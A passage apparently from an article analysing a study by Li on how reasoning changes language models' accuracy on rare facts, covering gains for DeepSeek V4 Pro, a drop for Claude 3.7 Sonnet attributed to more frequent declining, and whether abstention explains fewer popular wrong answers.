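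DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, by 17.3 points overall and from 16.5% to 46.4% on tier 6. Its parameters were presumably the same in both runs, so it must have stored many of these facts without being able to recall them directly. At the other extreme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 11 points, which Li attributes largely to the model declining to answer more often.

Li's figures don't separate popular wrong answers from other errors, so they can't show whether reasoning makes models less likely to give a popular answer in place of a rare one. Reasoning could help a model recall the right answer by considering several candidates, which would raise its accuracy on rare facts. It could also help the model detect that its answer is uncertain and decline to give one, which would remove popular wrong answers without adding correct ones. Among Claude models, Li found guess rates as low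 as 3% with reasoning and as high as 28% without it, so declining more often could account for at least some of any reduction in popular wrong answers.
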